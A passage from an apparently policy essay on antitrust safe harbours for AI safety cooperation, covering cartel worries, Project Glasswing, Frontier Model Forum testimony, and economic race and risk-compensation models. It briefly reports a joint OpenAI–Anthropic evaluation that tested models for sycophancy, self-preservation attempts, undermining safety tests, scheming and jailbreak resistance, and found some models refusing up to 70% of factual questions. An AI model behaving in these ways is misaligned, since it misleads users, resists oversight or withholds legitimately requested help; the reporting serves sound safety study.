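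The cost of audits can have the same effect. The Townhall column argues that audits are a fixed cost, which a large company can easily absorb but a start-up cannot. A $5 million audit would take 0.01 per cent of annual revenue for a developer that brings in $50 billion, and 25 per cent for a start-up that brings in $20 million.

A competitor, a Trump adviser and critics of corporate power have all questioned the motives behind the proposed exemption. Aidan Gomez of Cohere called Amodei's proposal the latest in a series of attempts by Silicon Valley's established companies to shape regulation. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar and now co-chair of the President's council of science and technology advisers, described Anthropic and OpenAI as a duopoly and their request as a pretext for a cartel, according to Clubic. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), a Washington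 Monthly article, calls the request "a ruse".

Gomez, like Zuckerberg, has a commercial interest in the outcome, but the argument does not depend on his motives. It does need evidence of what the companies intend, which critics have so far mostly inferred from who would benefit. Alford has a less sinister explanation: he thinks the laboratories want an exemption because none of them is willing to slow down alone while its rivals go at full speed. Both explanations could be true of the same company, since a rule that protects the public from a dangerous race can also protect the companies that wrote it from competition, and they may welcome both effects.

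The critics also doubt the people who would judge developers' safety. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside the companies and names METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, as a suitable body. Sacks disputes METR's independence. The American Conservative claims that some of METR's money comes from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic, but acknowledges that METR says it takes no money from AI companies. This is a reason to let a public body choose the evaluators, but it has little bearing on whether two laboratories should be able to share a test.

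Ownership links strengthen the worry about a cartel. According to AI Central, Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI, and a stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to Amazon's earnings in the first quarter of 2026. A meeting of Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI would therefore involve fewer than four independent interests.

How much of this applies to research alone depends mainly on who may join and who sees the results. Suppose five large developers devise a good test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, and let any developer use it. A start-up then gets a free test that it could not have afforded to develop. Suppose instead that the five keep the test to themselves, and a regulator later makes passing it a condition of sale. The start-up must then pass a test that its rivals designed and have had years to practise on. In both cases the developers did only research together,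 so a ban on discussing prices or release dates would not have prevented the second outcome.

However, some findings have to stay within a limited group. Publishing a working method for defeating safeguards, for example, would help attackers as well as start-ups. The risk of entrenchment is greatest if the group's members alone decide whom to admit.

### Project Glasswing and exclusive access

Project Glasswing, a consortium that Anthropic set up in 2026, shows how this could happen. Its members searched critical infrastructure for weaknesses using Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was unusually good at finding security flaws, and shared sensitive technical information with one another. Anthropic gave only members access to the model.

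ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication on competition policy, criticised the arrangement in April. According to AI Central's summary, it argued that the consortium could violate section 1 of the Sherman Act and that AI companies have a record of exaggerating security risks to justify restricting access to their models.

The restriction had a security reason, since a model that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. It also had a commercial effect, because a company inside the project could repair its software with a tool that its competitors could not buy. An outsider cannot easily tell how far Anthropic's caution served the public and how far it served Anthropic, and those interests may not have conflicted.

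The criticism is weaker as a legal claim, because section 1 does not cover a developer's own choice of customers. A plaintiff would have to challenge something the members had agreed among themselves. The White House also helped keep the group small. According to Zvi, in *AI #166*, it in effect vetoed Anthropic's plan to extend corporate access from about 50 companies to about 120. Officials worried, among other things, that wider access would leave too little of the model's capacity for the government.

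Under present law, a competitor can at least try to challenge an agreement that shuts it out. An exemption that covered projects like Glasswing without requiring fair terms of admission would take that possibility away. Refusing to grant an exemption would not prevent exclusive access, however, since Glasswing came about without one.

### What the opponents would do instead

Those who think existing law is sufficient mostly want the agencies to explain it better, by updating the 2014 cybersecurity statement to cover AI and answering requests for clearance faster. Until then, companies could cooperate as Mondaq advises, by defining a project narrowly, sharing as little competitively sensitive information as they can, making their commercial decisions separately, and considering whom the project might exclude. A company that followed this advice would still risk a private suit.

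Hanley and Rao want safety talks to have a proper structure as an interim arrangement "until real leadership arrives in Washington". They think the talks fill a gap that public authorities should fill, and they do not see the suspicious request for an exemption as a reason for the companies to stop talking.

Others who fear entrenchment would rely on liability. The Townhall column criticizes Amodei's essay for not mentioning it, and argues that liability, unlike the cost of an audit, grows with what a product does. Liability would also cover some harms that customers ignore, because injured third parties can sue. But it works poorly for the largest harms. A company worth $50 billion cannot pay for a trillion dollars of damage, so the threat of a suit gives it little reason to reduce the part of the risk that exceeds its value.

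Several critics support binding public rules. The Chamber contributor who distrusted the developers' incentives wanted regulation in advance. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a law review article, also favours it, arguing that a small and well-entrenched oligopoly controls the technology and that advance rules are likely to work better than later antitrust suits. Persuasion's *We Need an AI Regulator* calls for a dedicated public body. On this point the critics are close to Amodei, who also prefers regulation to voluntary cooperation.

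Congress has several proposals to choose from. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* describes a framework from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, as well as Senate negotiations between John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar over a law that would require safeguards and give the federal government a role in testing. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a cabinet-level agency. None of these was law as of September, and supporters of an exemption can fairly ask what should happen in the meantime.

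Public rules can also entrench large companies. Townhall's example of regulatory capture is the Civil Aeronautics Board, the former US airline regulator, which in 40 years never approved a new major carrier. The Board was a government agency that controlled who could enter the market, so the example is stronger evidence against a badly designed regulator than against a safe harbour for research. Congress could spare small developers by applying the rules only to companies above a certain size, but large companies would then have an interest in where it set the threshold.

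A few companies may already be writing the rules. In August the administration was preparing a framework for early access to the most powerful models, but it had not published which models would count or who the "trusted partners" would be. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) quotes a source as saying that only a handful of companies attended the briefing, and smaller laboratories feared that the result would entrench the dominant ones. Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill in Congress, which Zvi's *AI #191* describes as weaker than a similar proposal, the FRONTIER Act. Neither the framework nor the draft needed an antitrust exemption, so critics who worry about a few companies writing the rules have to watch the regulator as closely as the companies.

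Rules would not remove the need for shared research either. A law that requires developers to test for dangerous capabilities works only if the tests can detect them, and the companies that the law would govern have much of the knowledge needed to design such tests.

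## Whether fear of antitrust law holds back safety research

A safe harbour can lead to more joint safety research only if antitrust law helps prevent it now. If companies hold back because they want to protect their secrets or have too few researchers, changing the law will make little difference. The evidence consists of testimony, the companies' behaviour under existing law, and the record of two older safe harbours.

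### The testimony on distillation

The most specific evidence comes from Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of six large developers. On 4 June 2026 he told a House subcommittee that countering distillation by foreign laboratories is difficult because the information needed is scattered among many companies. He said the Forum had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and that its members had "not had a conversation" about how to counter it (transcript in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). When the subcommittee's chairman returned to the subject, Meserole blamed "a lack of clarity about what actually can be done".

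Meserole was speaking under oath about meetings he would have known of, so there is little reason to doubt that the conversation never took place. His explanation is harder to check, and he may have an interest in it, because the Forum depends on industry support and its members would benefit from more legal protection. But in his prepared statement, *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), he requested clear guidance on what companies may share, especially about distillation, rather than an exemption.

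Distillation is a useful test because the usual commercial reasons for not helping a rival are weak here. A laboratory that copies an American model takes away an advantage the developer paid for, and can do the same to other developers. Meserole told the subcommittee that American models' lead over foreign ones had shrunk from between 12 and 18 months to roughly four to six, and he thought distillation was part of the reason. If companies with that much at stake didn't even discuss a response, legal caution is a believable explanation.

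Whether a research-only safe harbour would help depends on what kind of response they had in mind. Just Security lists the data that the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, would like companies to share: account indicators, network origins, patterns of behaviour, and hashed prompts (prompts turned into codes, so that two companies can look for matches without showing each other the text). Much of this resembles the technical data that the agencies' 2014 statement on cybersecurity treats as harmless, and a research-only safe harbour could easily cover it. But companies might also want to agree to refuse the same customers, or to keep new models from the general public for a while. A lawyer would have good reason to hesitate over these agreements, because they are about products. The best-documented case of legal fear may therefore partly concern conduct that a research-only safe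 harbour wouldn't protect.

### What the companies and their allies report

In 2024 the Institute for Law & AI predicted that cautious company lawyers would allow little contact between rival developers' employees. That prediction has been fairly tested, since the antitrust agencies have issued no guidance on AI safety and have withdrawn their general guidelines. Cooperation between the companies as organisations has grown anyway. The institute may still be right about informal contact between engineers, which outsiders can't see.

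Just Security also reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have suggested for years that antitrust concerns hinder work on security risks. Employees of leading developers apparently say the same off the record, and often mention the advice of in-house counsel. These remarks are less likely to be lobbying than public statements are, but nobody else can check them. Apart from distillation, the article names no project that a company's lawyers stopped.

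Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who want the protection, or who work for companies that do. It still deserves attention, because these people also receive the legal advice. But a company that would rather not help a competitor can blame its lawyers without losing anything by it, so the companies' actions are more informative than these statements.

### The joint evaluation and the Forum's agreement

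In the summer of 2025, about half a year after the agencies withdrew the old guidelines, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. Both published their findings in August.

Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), willingness to help with misuse, attempts at self-preservation, and the ability to undermine safety tests. Overall, o3 and o4-mini behaved at least as well as Anthropic's own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to go along with harmful requests, and every model tested from either company except o3 showed some sycophancy.

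OpenAI tested how Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 handled conflicting instructions, whether they resisted jailbreaks, how often they made up facts, and whether they schemed against their instructions. The Claude models handled conflicting instructions well but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. In some of the factual tests they declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions, which reduced false statements but also made the models less useful.

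So two fierce competitors let each other look for faults in their products and publish the results, with no safe harbour to protect them. But this was an easy case legally, because the models were already on sale and a company can do a good deal of testing on a rival's public model without any agreement. The agreement mainly let each company's testers work with some of the other's outer safeguards relaxed. Antitrust worries may have kept unreleased models out of the exercise, as Felstead suggests, but we can't tell from the exercise whether they did.

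The Forum's arrangement covers more companies and is meant to last. All six members have a voluntary agreement on sharing information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities specific to the most advanced models, according to Meserole's written testimony. The agreement covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats as well as cyberattacks. The Forum runs a private channel for these exchanges and has allocated more than $10 million to security research and evaluations.

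All six companies joined, so their legal departments must have found acceptable terms. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that antitrust law prevents companies from sharing safety findings at all. But membership alone doesn't show how much they share or how long a warning waits for a lawyer's approval. Sharing could be limited or slow even under a well-drafted agreement.

### The talks of 2026 and the planned standards body

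OpenAI's Chris Lehane said on 15 September that the safety talks between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind needed no antitrust waiver. The talks did not seem to be about a wider agreement to slow development, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by Asianet Newsable. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* reports that Lehane also said Anthropic had proposed a limited waiver. OpenAI and Anthropic thus took different views of the same law, and Anthropic, the more cautious of the two, stayed in the talks.

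Lehane's statement should be treated with the same caution as the companies' complaints about the law, because OpenAI could hardly have announced that it had spent weeks in talks that required a waiver it didn't have. The fact that the talks took place is better evidence than his opinion on whether they were legal.

On the same day, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reported that he had called in July for an American organisation, funded mostly by the industry, to test the most powerful systems before release. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which US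 brokerage firms regulate themselves.

Further details come from unnamed sources. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that its tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and that it would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. She adds that her outlet had not verified the report. OpenAI's confirmation establishes only that work was under way. At the end of September the body was still a plan, with no published rules or enforcement powers.

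Even as a plan, it counts against the strongest version of the premise. A body that sets tests for rivals' products and decides who may audit them carries more antitrust risk than a shared research project. FINRA has some protection from antitrust claims because a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. The AI companies would have no such protection. Stan reports that they first wanted federal oversight but went on without it after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

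Ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, have also joined six governments in signing the "Paris call for AI safety and security". The signatories agreed to develop and follow common technical standards, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Google and Meta did not sign. American antitrust law applies to them as well as to OpenAI, so the law alone can't explain why OpenAI signed and they didn't.

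Legal fear may have little effect on large, prominent projects but a considerable effect on small, quick ones, which would reconcile all this with the complaints about cautious lawyers. The Institute for Law & AI predicted roughly this pattern. A chief executive who wants a standards body can overrule the legal department or hire outside counsel to find a way, but a researcher who wants to call someone at another laboratory about an odd result can do neither.

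The fear may also have grown since the consumers' suit of September 2026. The complaint isn't about shared research, but a nervous lawyer may not draw that distinction. Evidence from 2025 could therefore understate the level of caution in 2027.

### What happened after the laws of 1984 and 2015

Two earlier laws provide a rough test of whether fear of antitrust law was a large obstacle to cooperation in other industries. If it was, cooperation should have increased after Congress reduced the legal risk.

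The first is the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, which reduced the liability of joint research ventures that notified the government. The notices appear in the Federal Register. By the end of 1998, companies had registered more than 700 ventures, according to the National Science Board. New registrations peaked at about 115 in 1995 and fell to about 30 in 1998.

Many companies thought the protection was worth some paperwork, but we can't tell from the figures how many of the ventures would have existed without it. Nobody had to register before 1984, so there is no earlier count for comparison, and companies that would have gone ahead anyway still had good reason to file a notice and get the protection. Anxiety about Japanese competition also gave American companies a motive to pool their research in those years. The numbers fell after 1995 even though Congress had not made the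 protection any less generous, so something other than antitrust law must have been driving them by then.

There is better evidence that the fear existed in cybersecurity. In 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC acknowledged that some companies hesitated to share threat information because "they have been counseled" that it might raise antitrust concerns (quoted in Just Security). The agencies had no obvious reason to exaggerate this. Congress then passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which removed the antitrust risk and protected companies from some other kinds of liability.

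Take-up was poor, at least in the part that auditors have examined. The Department of Homeland Security's Automated Indicator Sharing programme lets companies and agencies exchange signs of an attack, such as a malicious internet address. In 2020 the department's inspector general reported that more organisations had joined but few supplied any data. He attributed the programme's slow progress partly to this and partly to delays over technical standards and a shortage of staff. In a 2024 audit he found that the number of indicators shared had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022, largely because one important federal partner had stopped contributing over security concerns.

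None of those reasons involves antitrust. But the audits cover sharing through a government system, while the antitrust clause of the 2015 law protects companies that share with one another, so private exchanges may have flourished without appearing in any audit. Counts of indicators can also mislead, because a single large contributor can distort them and many outdated addresses can be less useful than one timely warning. The audits are good evidence that legal protection doesn't create a working exchange by itself, but they provide little evidence of whether it helped the exchanges that did work.

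### Other reasons to keep findings private

Apart from fear of antitrust law, the most obvious reason for companies to withhold safety research is to protect trade secrets. A thorough account of why a model deceived its testers may reveal how its developer trained it, and some techniques for making a model safer also make it more capable. Toner (2026) warned the Senate Judiciary Committee in April that companies must not use concerns about intellectual property as an excuse for withholding information about risks. She was referring to information for governments and the public, which antitrust law hardly stops companies from sharing, so their reluctance to share it must have other causes.

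Fear of liability may also discourage developers from sharing safety information. A developer that tells a rival about a dangerous fault creates a record that it knew of the fault, and an injured person's lawyer may later ask for that record. An antitrust safe harbour would not reduce that risk. It also would not address the uncertainty about export controls, which Meserole raised alongside antitrust, or his worry that information given voluntarily to a government agency might become public.

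Just Security considers fear of antitrust law a central factor, but acknowledges that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and Elon Musk has fought OpenAI in court. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic were the two companies that tested each other's models, so hostility is at most a partial explanation. Lack of staff time may be just as important. Preparing a test for another company's use takes researchers away from their own models, and a change in the law would not free up their time.

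These explanations imply different behaviour by companies, so better evidence could separate them. One test is to look at what companies publish. A developer that publishes a finding on its own initiative makes no agreement with anyone, so it runs little antitrust risk. If it neither publishes a harmless finding nor shares it privately, the reason is more likely to be secrecy or lack of time than fear of antitrust law. This test doesn't work for findings that would help attackers, which a careful company wouldn't publish anyway. Another test is to compare how freely a company shares with rivals and with universities or government institutes. Fear of antitrust law should restrict sharing with rivals much more, while fear of creating damaging records should restrict both kinds of sharing.

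Differences between companies would also help identify the cause. Hostility should affect particular pairs of companies, a shortage of staff should affect small companies most, and legal fear should be strongest in companies that already have antitrust trouble. A federal court has found Google to be an illegal monopolist in online search, so it should be among the most timid, but it joined both the Forum's agreement and the talks on a standards body.

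The developers' legal departments hold the most direct evidence. A congressional committee could ask each developer how many proposals for joint safety work its lawyers reviewed in a year, how many they rejected or narrowed, how long the reviews took, and which law the lawyers cited. The companies could provide totals without disclosing the advice itself. So far they have shown little interest in having their fears examined. By mid-September no frontier laboratory had accepted the Antitrust Division's offer of a meeting, though a company might stay away for fear of drawing attention to its plans.

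If the Justice Department publishes clear guidance on AI safety, the result will be a natural experiment, because legal fear should ease within months while trade secrets and staff shortages remain unchanged. The Forum could make a before-and-after comparison possible by starting now to record how many warnings pass through its channel and how long each takes to clear legal review.

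## Whether shared safety research weakens the incentive to cut corners

If a safe harbour worked as its supporters hope, developers would do much more safety research together and have better tests and safeguards. But each company would still decide how much time to spend on them before a release, so it could still cut corners by skipping or shortening safety work to save time or money.

Felstead suggests that collaborating on safety research is one way for developers to avoid a race to the bottom. The suggestion is plausible but incomplete, because developers race for the value of being first, and it isn't obvious that better research would reduce that value. Economists have studied this question mostly with mathematical models, which can show what effects are possible and what they depend on. Hardly anyone has observed those effects inside an AI company.

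### A worked example

A developer that releases a new model without testing it gains a lead over its rivals and saves the cost of testing, but runs a greater risk of an accident. If it cares only about profit, it will skip the tests when the value of the lead plus the cost saved exceeds its expected accident loss, which is the probability of an accident multiplied by the damage the developer itself would suffer.

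The table uses invented numbers, in millions of dollars, and assumes that testing would prevent the accident altogether.

| Effect of shared research | Value of the lead | Cost of testing | Own expected accident loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 10 | 15 | Skips (40 against 15) |
| Testing is cheaper | 30 | 2 | 15 | Skips (32 against 15) |
| Testing is cheaper and faster | 5 | 2 | 15 | Tests (7 against 15) |
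| Testing is cheaper and faster, and untested models are safer | 5 | 2 | 5 | Skips (7 against 5) |

Cutting the cost of testing by four-fifths doesn't change the decision, because the developer was skipping the tests mainly to save time. Cheaper testing would still matter to a company with less to gain from being first. Suppose being first were worth 10 to the company. If the tests cost 10, running them would cost 20 in total, including the lost lead, against 15 for skipping them, so the company would skip them. If the tests cost 2, the total would fall to 12 and the company would run them. But being first is probably worth most to frontier developers.

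Faster testing reduces the value of the lead a developer gains by skipping tests. Suppose testing takes 60 days and each day of delay costs the developer $500,000. The delay then costs $30 million, the figure in the table. If researchers replace weeks of specialists' work with a ten-day test, the delay costs only $5 million. So joint research is more likely to change a developer's decision if it saves time than if it only saves money.

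In the last row, the shared findings also make untested models less dangerous, so the developer goes back to skipping the tests. Its expected accident loss is still only 5, compared with 15 before developers shared any research. Sharing research can therefore make the public safer while leaving developers just as willing to skip tests.

The example also leaves out the harm to everyone else. If an accident costs other people ten times what it costs the developer, the total expected loss is 165 in the first two rows, nothing in the third and 55 in the fourth. A developer that had to pay for the total loss would run the tests in every case.

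A race model in *To regulate or not* (2019) also separates the expense of following safety procedures from the delay they cause. But in that model, a participant who ignores the procedures puts only itself at risk, so the model is a poor guide to accidents that mostly hurt other people.

### What the race models assume and find

The best-known model is in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. They differ in skill, and each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, and the team with the highest score wins (summarised in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, 2021). The winner's safety level then determines the probability of a disaster that destroys all the value of the technology.

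The model also includes enmity, which measures how much a team minds a rival's victory. At an enmity of 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad for a team as a disaster. If the teams know one another's skill, they reach an equilibrium, a set of choices that no team would change on its own. In this equilibrium, the leading team's safety equals its lead in skill divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

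With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, for example, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.4, the safety level rises to 0.5 and the chance of disaster falls to 50%. The leader can't choose a higher level because the second team would then prefer to overtake it by being more reckless.

The model doesn't include shared research, but it is easy to add. Suppose better methods halve the amount by which safety slows a team down. The leader in the first example can then raise its safety level to 0.4, which cuts the chance of disaster from 80% to 60%, the same kind of benefit that faster testing brings in the other model.

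But the benefit would disappear if the shared work also taught the second team how to build more capable models and halved the leader's advantage, because safety would return to 0.2. Safety research and capability research overlap. The Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of models that reason in steps before answering, which improves their performance and makes them easier to oversee.

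Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that no company wants to be the only careful one. They made the argument without a formal model, much as supporters of a statute do now. They noted that care takes time and money, and may also limit what a product can do or require a company to give up a profitable product entirely.

Askell and her co-authors acknowledged that much depends on the assumption that being first is an advantage. Companies that enter a market later can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some economists think these advantages often outweigh those of going first. In that case the 30 in the worked example is too high, and cheaper testing would do more good. Askell and her co-authors also pointed out that AI development may be a race with no finish line, where companies try to stay ahead indefinitely.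 That seems a better description of companies that release new models every few months than a single contest for a final prize.

"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" lists five conditions that make cooperation easier: trust, large shared gains, small losses for a company that is careful when its rivals aren't, small gains for a company that exploits its rivals' caution, and large shared losses if everyone is careless. It also proposes joint research as one way to encourage cooperation. Such research could plausibly build trust, and faster tests would reduce what a careful company loses by testing when its rivals don't. Joint research would do less to reduce the gains from exploiting a rival's caution, which depend on what customers and investors pay for a lead.

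*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, the Chicago study by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), concerns a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or surpass people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. When the same industry resources are spread over more firms, the firms put more into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises.

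In the model, firms above a critical market size race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. Wioletta Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it raced, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

The result that matters most for joint research is that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner but may raise or lower the risk that comes with it. Extra resources can reduce the risk in a market with few firms, because the firms spend some of them on safety, but can increase it in a crowded market.

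Joint research resembles an increase in resources, because firms no longer each pay for the same work. The model therefore suggests that developers might put part of the saving into safety if there are few of them, but would be more likely to use it to go faster if there are many. We can't tell which case describes the AI industry without guessing how much AGI would be worth and how dangerous it would be.

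### Whether faster safety progress can stop a race

In Armstrong's model, each team gains safety by slowing down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) treats safety as a body of knowledge that grows over time, which is closer to what shared research produces. Two companies choose how fast to develop their models. Existing safety knowledge can handle models up to a certain level of capability, and this safety threshold rises at a steady rate that is slower than the companies' top speed. Once the more advanced model passes the threshold, both companies face the risk of a disaster that would end their profits.

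The paper compares two patterns of behaviour. In one, both companies always develop at top speed. In the other, called pacing, tied companies advance together at the threshold, and a company that has moved ahead may wait for its rival and for safety knowledge to catch up. Pacing can happen without any agreement, because each company wants to avoid the disaster and knows how its rival will respond.

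Faster safety progress favours pacing. The simplest version of the model assumes a constant risk of disaster whenever capability is above the threshold. In the paper's example, a company's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2 and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1. With the risk set at 0.3, racing is an equilibrium and pacing is not if safety knowledge grows at half the top development speed. At eight-tenths of that speed, either pattern can persist. At nine-tenths, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

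The reason is that a company that stays at the threshold grows as fast as safety knowledge does. When safety knowledge grows almost as fast as the company could, the company loses little by staying safe. Faster testing helps in the worked example for much the same reason.

This is the best theoretical support for the idea that shared research could weaken the race, but the example needs a very large improvement. Safety progress must rise from half of top speed to nine-tenths before racing stops being an equilibrium, and nobody knows how much joint research would speed it up. If the danger starts at zero and increases steadily with the distance above the threshold, racing remains an equilibrium at low enough levels of risk, however close safety progress comes to top speed. When racing and pacing are both equilibria, companies can keep racing even though both would earn more by pacing. The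 model also includes nobody who pays for safety progress, so it doesn't show who would do the research.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) is less encouraging. In its model, three labs compete for a commercial prize during a period in which AI increasingly does AI research. The labs get through this period in 18 months, but a common rule on the share of computing power they spend on research would lengthen it to 69 months.

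In Gan's baseline, each lab spends 5% of its computing power on safety. If every lab had to spend 25%, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%, compared with 4.1% under the common rule. More safety work helps a good deal in the model, but most of the danger remains because the labs are still racing. These figures are not forecasts. The 75% starting probability comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats it as the upper end of a range.

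The calculation may also understate the benefit of joint research. In Gan's formula, five times as much computing power speeds up safety learning by only about 60%. Three labs that pooled different findings might do better than three labs that each spent more on similar work.

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. He concludes that its audits could reduce risk but would not slow the race, because each lab would still gain as much from speeding up. The same reasoning applies to a research-only safe harbour, which would not cover agreements that remove the time pressure directly.

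Gan also finds that if every lab published its capability findings immediately, the labs would slow to the coordinated pace, because none could get ahead. In Armstrong's model, however, helping the second team catch up makes the leader less careful. The two results conflict because Armstrong's teams can still overtake one another by neglecting safety, while perfect openness in Gan's model makes overtaking impossible. Real companies keep some work private and publish the rest late, as Gan acknowledges, so partial sharing of capability research could well leave the race unchanged or make it closer.

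### Risk compensation

The last row of the worked example shows risk compensation, which is taking more risk because a safety improvement has made each risky act less dangerous. Robert Trager and several co-authors have studied it in AI competition, and *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) lets readers try one of their models.

The model starts with a curve that shows the highest performance a company can achieve at each level of safety. A research breakthrough shifts the curve, so that a system with the same performance becomes safer. The company can keep the same performance and enjoy the extra safety, or build a more powerful system that is as risky as the old one. Competition pushes it towards the second choice. Modeling Cooperation, which built the tool with Trager, says in *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* that this can wipe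 out the breakthrough's whole safety benefit.

More powerful systems may also be harder to make safe. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) calls this a safety tax and models it as the percentage by which safety falls when performance rises by 1% and safety spending stays the same. If that figure is 0.5%, a developer that uses its savings to raise performance by 10% loses about 5% of its safety unless it spends more on safety.

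Risk compensation doesn't require competition. *Notes on risk compensation* models a single lab that chooses how capable a system to build after others have done some safety work. The lab values both capability and life without AI, which a catastrophe would destroy. The next table uses invented numbers in a simple version of that model. The value of life without AI is 1, the highest useful capability is 3, and the probability of avoiding catastrophe depends on the ratio of capability to safety work.

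| Safety work done by others | Capability the lab chooses | Probability of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% |
| 8 | 3 | 69% |
| 16 | 3 | 83% |

With very little safety work, the lab thinks the system is too dangerous to build, so nothing goes wrong. As the technology gets safer, the lab finds it worthwhile to build more capable systems, and the total danger rises. Once the lab reaches the highest useful capability, further safety work reduces the danger.

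Aircraft seem to have followed this pattern. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, so there would be fewer crashes than there are now. But once planes were safe enough for ordinary travel, further safety work made each flight much less dangerous, because pilots had little to gain by flying recklessly.

Trager's model leads to a similar condition. Safety research reduces total harm when companies are already at a performance boundary, where higher performance is too expensive to be worth pursuing. If safety concerns are keeping them well below that boundary, a small improvement in safety may only lead them to hold back less. So safety research may be most useful when companies are not very concerned about safety, since the danger isn't what limits their performance.

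It is hard to say where frontier developers stand. Their spending suggests that they move about as fast as money and computing power allow, which would put them near the boundary and make shared safety research valuable. But OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work in 2026 for safety reasons, so danger sometimes limits their pace. New safeguards could shorten such pauses.

Modeling Cooperation says that risk compensation usually reduces the benefit of a safety technology without eliminating it, as with seat belts, although competition makes the compensation stronger. In Trager's model, better safety technology can increase total risk, but only under restrictive assumptions that the group thinks are very unlikely to hold in practice.

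Research on testing should cause less risk compensation than research on safeguards. A safeguard makes every model that uses it less dangerous, including models that nobody has tested properly, whereas a test only reveals danger, so a developer that ignores the test is no safer than before. A reassuring test result could still encourage a company to release a model more widely.

Shared research may also lead a company to do less safety work of its own, which *Notes on risk compensation* calls crowding out. A developer that receives a rival's findings might cut its own safety team and leave its models' capability unchanged. It would save money, and the public would gain less than expected from the amount of research shared.

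### Spillovers and free-riding

Because of crowding out, joint research might not increase the total amount of safety research. Economists have studied this problem for other kinds of research since the 1980s. The usual starting point is Claude d'Aspremont and Alexis Jacquemin's model in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (1988).

In one economic model, two firms first choose how much to spend on research that lowers their production costs, and then compete by choosing how much to sell. A fixed fraction of each firm's cost reduction, the spillover, reaches its rival free of charge. Under the model's assumptions, firms that set their research budgets together but still compete for customers do more research than firms that set them separately if the spillover exceeds one half, and less if it is below one half.

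Suppose firm A's research cuts its own costs by $1 per unit and the spillover is 0.8, so firm B's costs fall by 80 cents. B gains from its lower costs but loses because A has become a stronger competitor. In this model, a change in B's own costs affects B's sales twice as much as an equal change in A's costs. The net effect on B is therefore a gain, proportional to 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. A would ignore that gain if it set its research budget alone, but the two firms count it when they decide together, so they do more research.

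With a spillover of 0.2, the same calculation gives minus 0.6, so each firm's research now mainly hurts the other. When the firms decide together, they do less research to avoid this harm, even if neither intends anything improper.

Much safety research seems to belong in the high-spillover case. AI companies publish a good deal of it. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) reviews their published work and discusses what they have reason to study. Once a company publishes a method for testing whether a model deceives people, its rivals can use the method without paying.

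Safety research may also harm rivals less than the cost-cutting research in the 1988 model does. A developer that makes its model less likely to cause a disaster doesn't necessarily take customers from its rivals. It also benefits them, because a disaster would hurt them too, either directly or through public anger and new regulation. This strengthens the case that developers do too little safety research when each decides alone, and would do more if they decided together.

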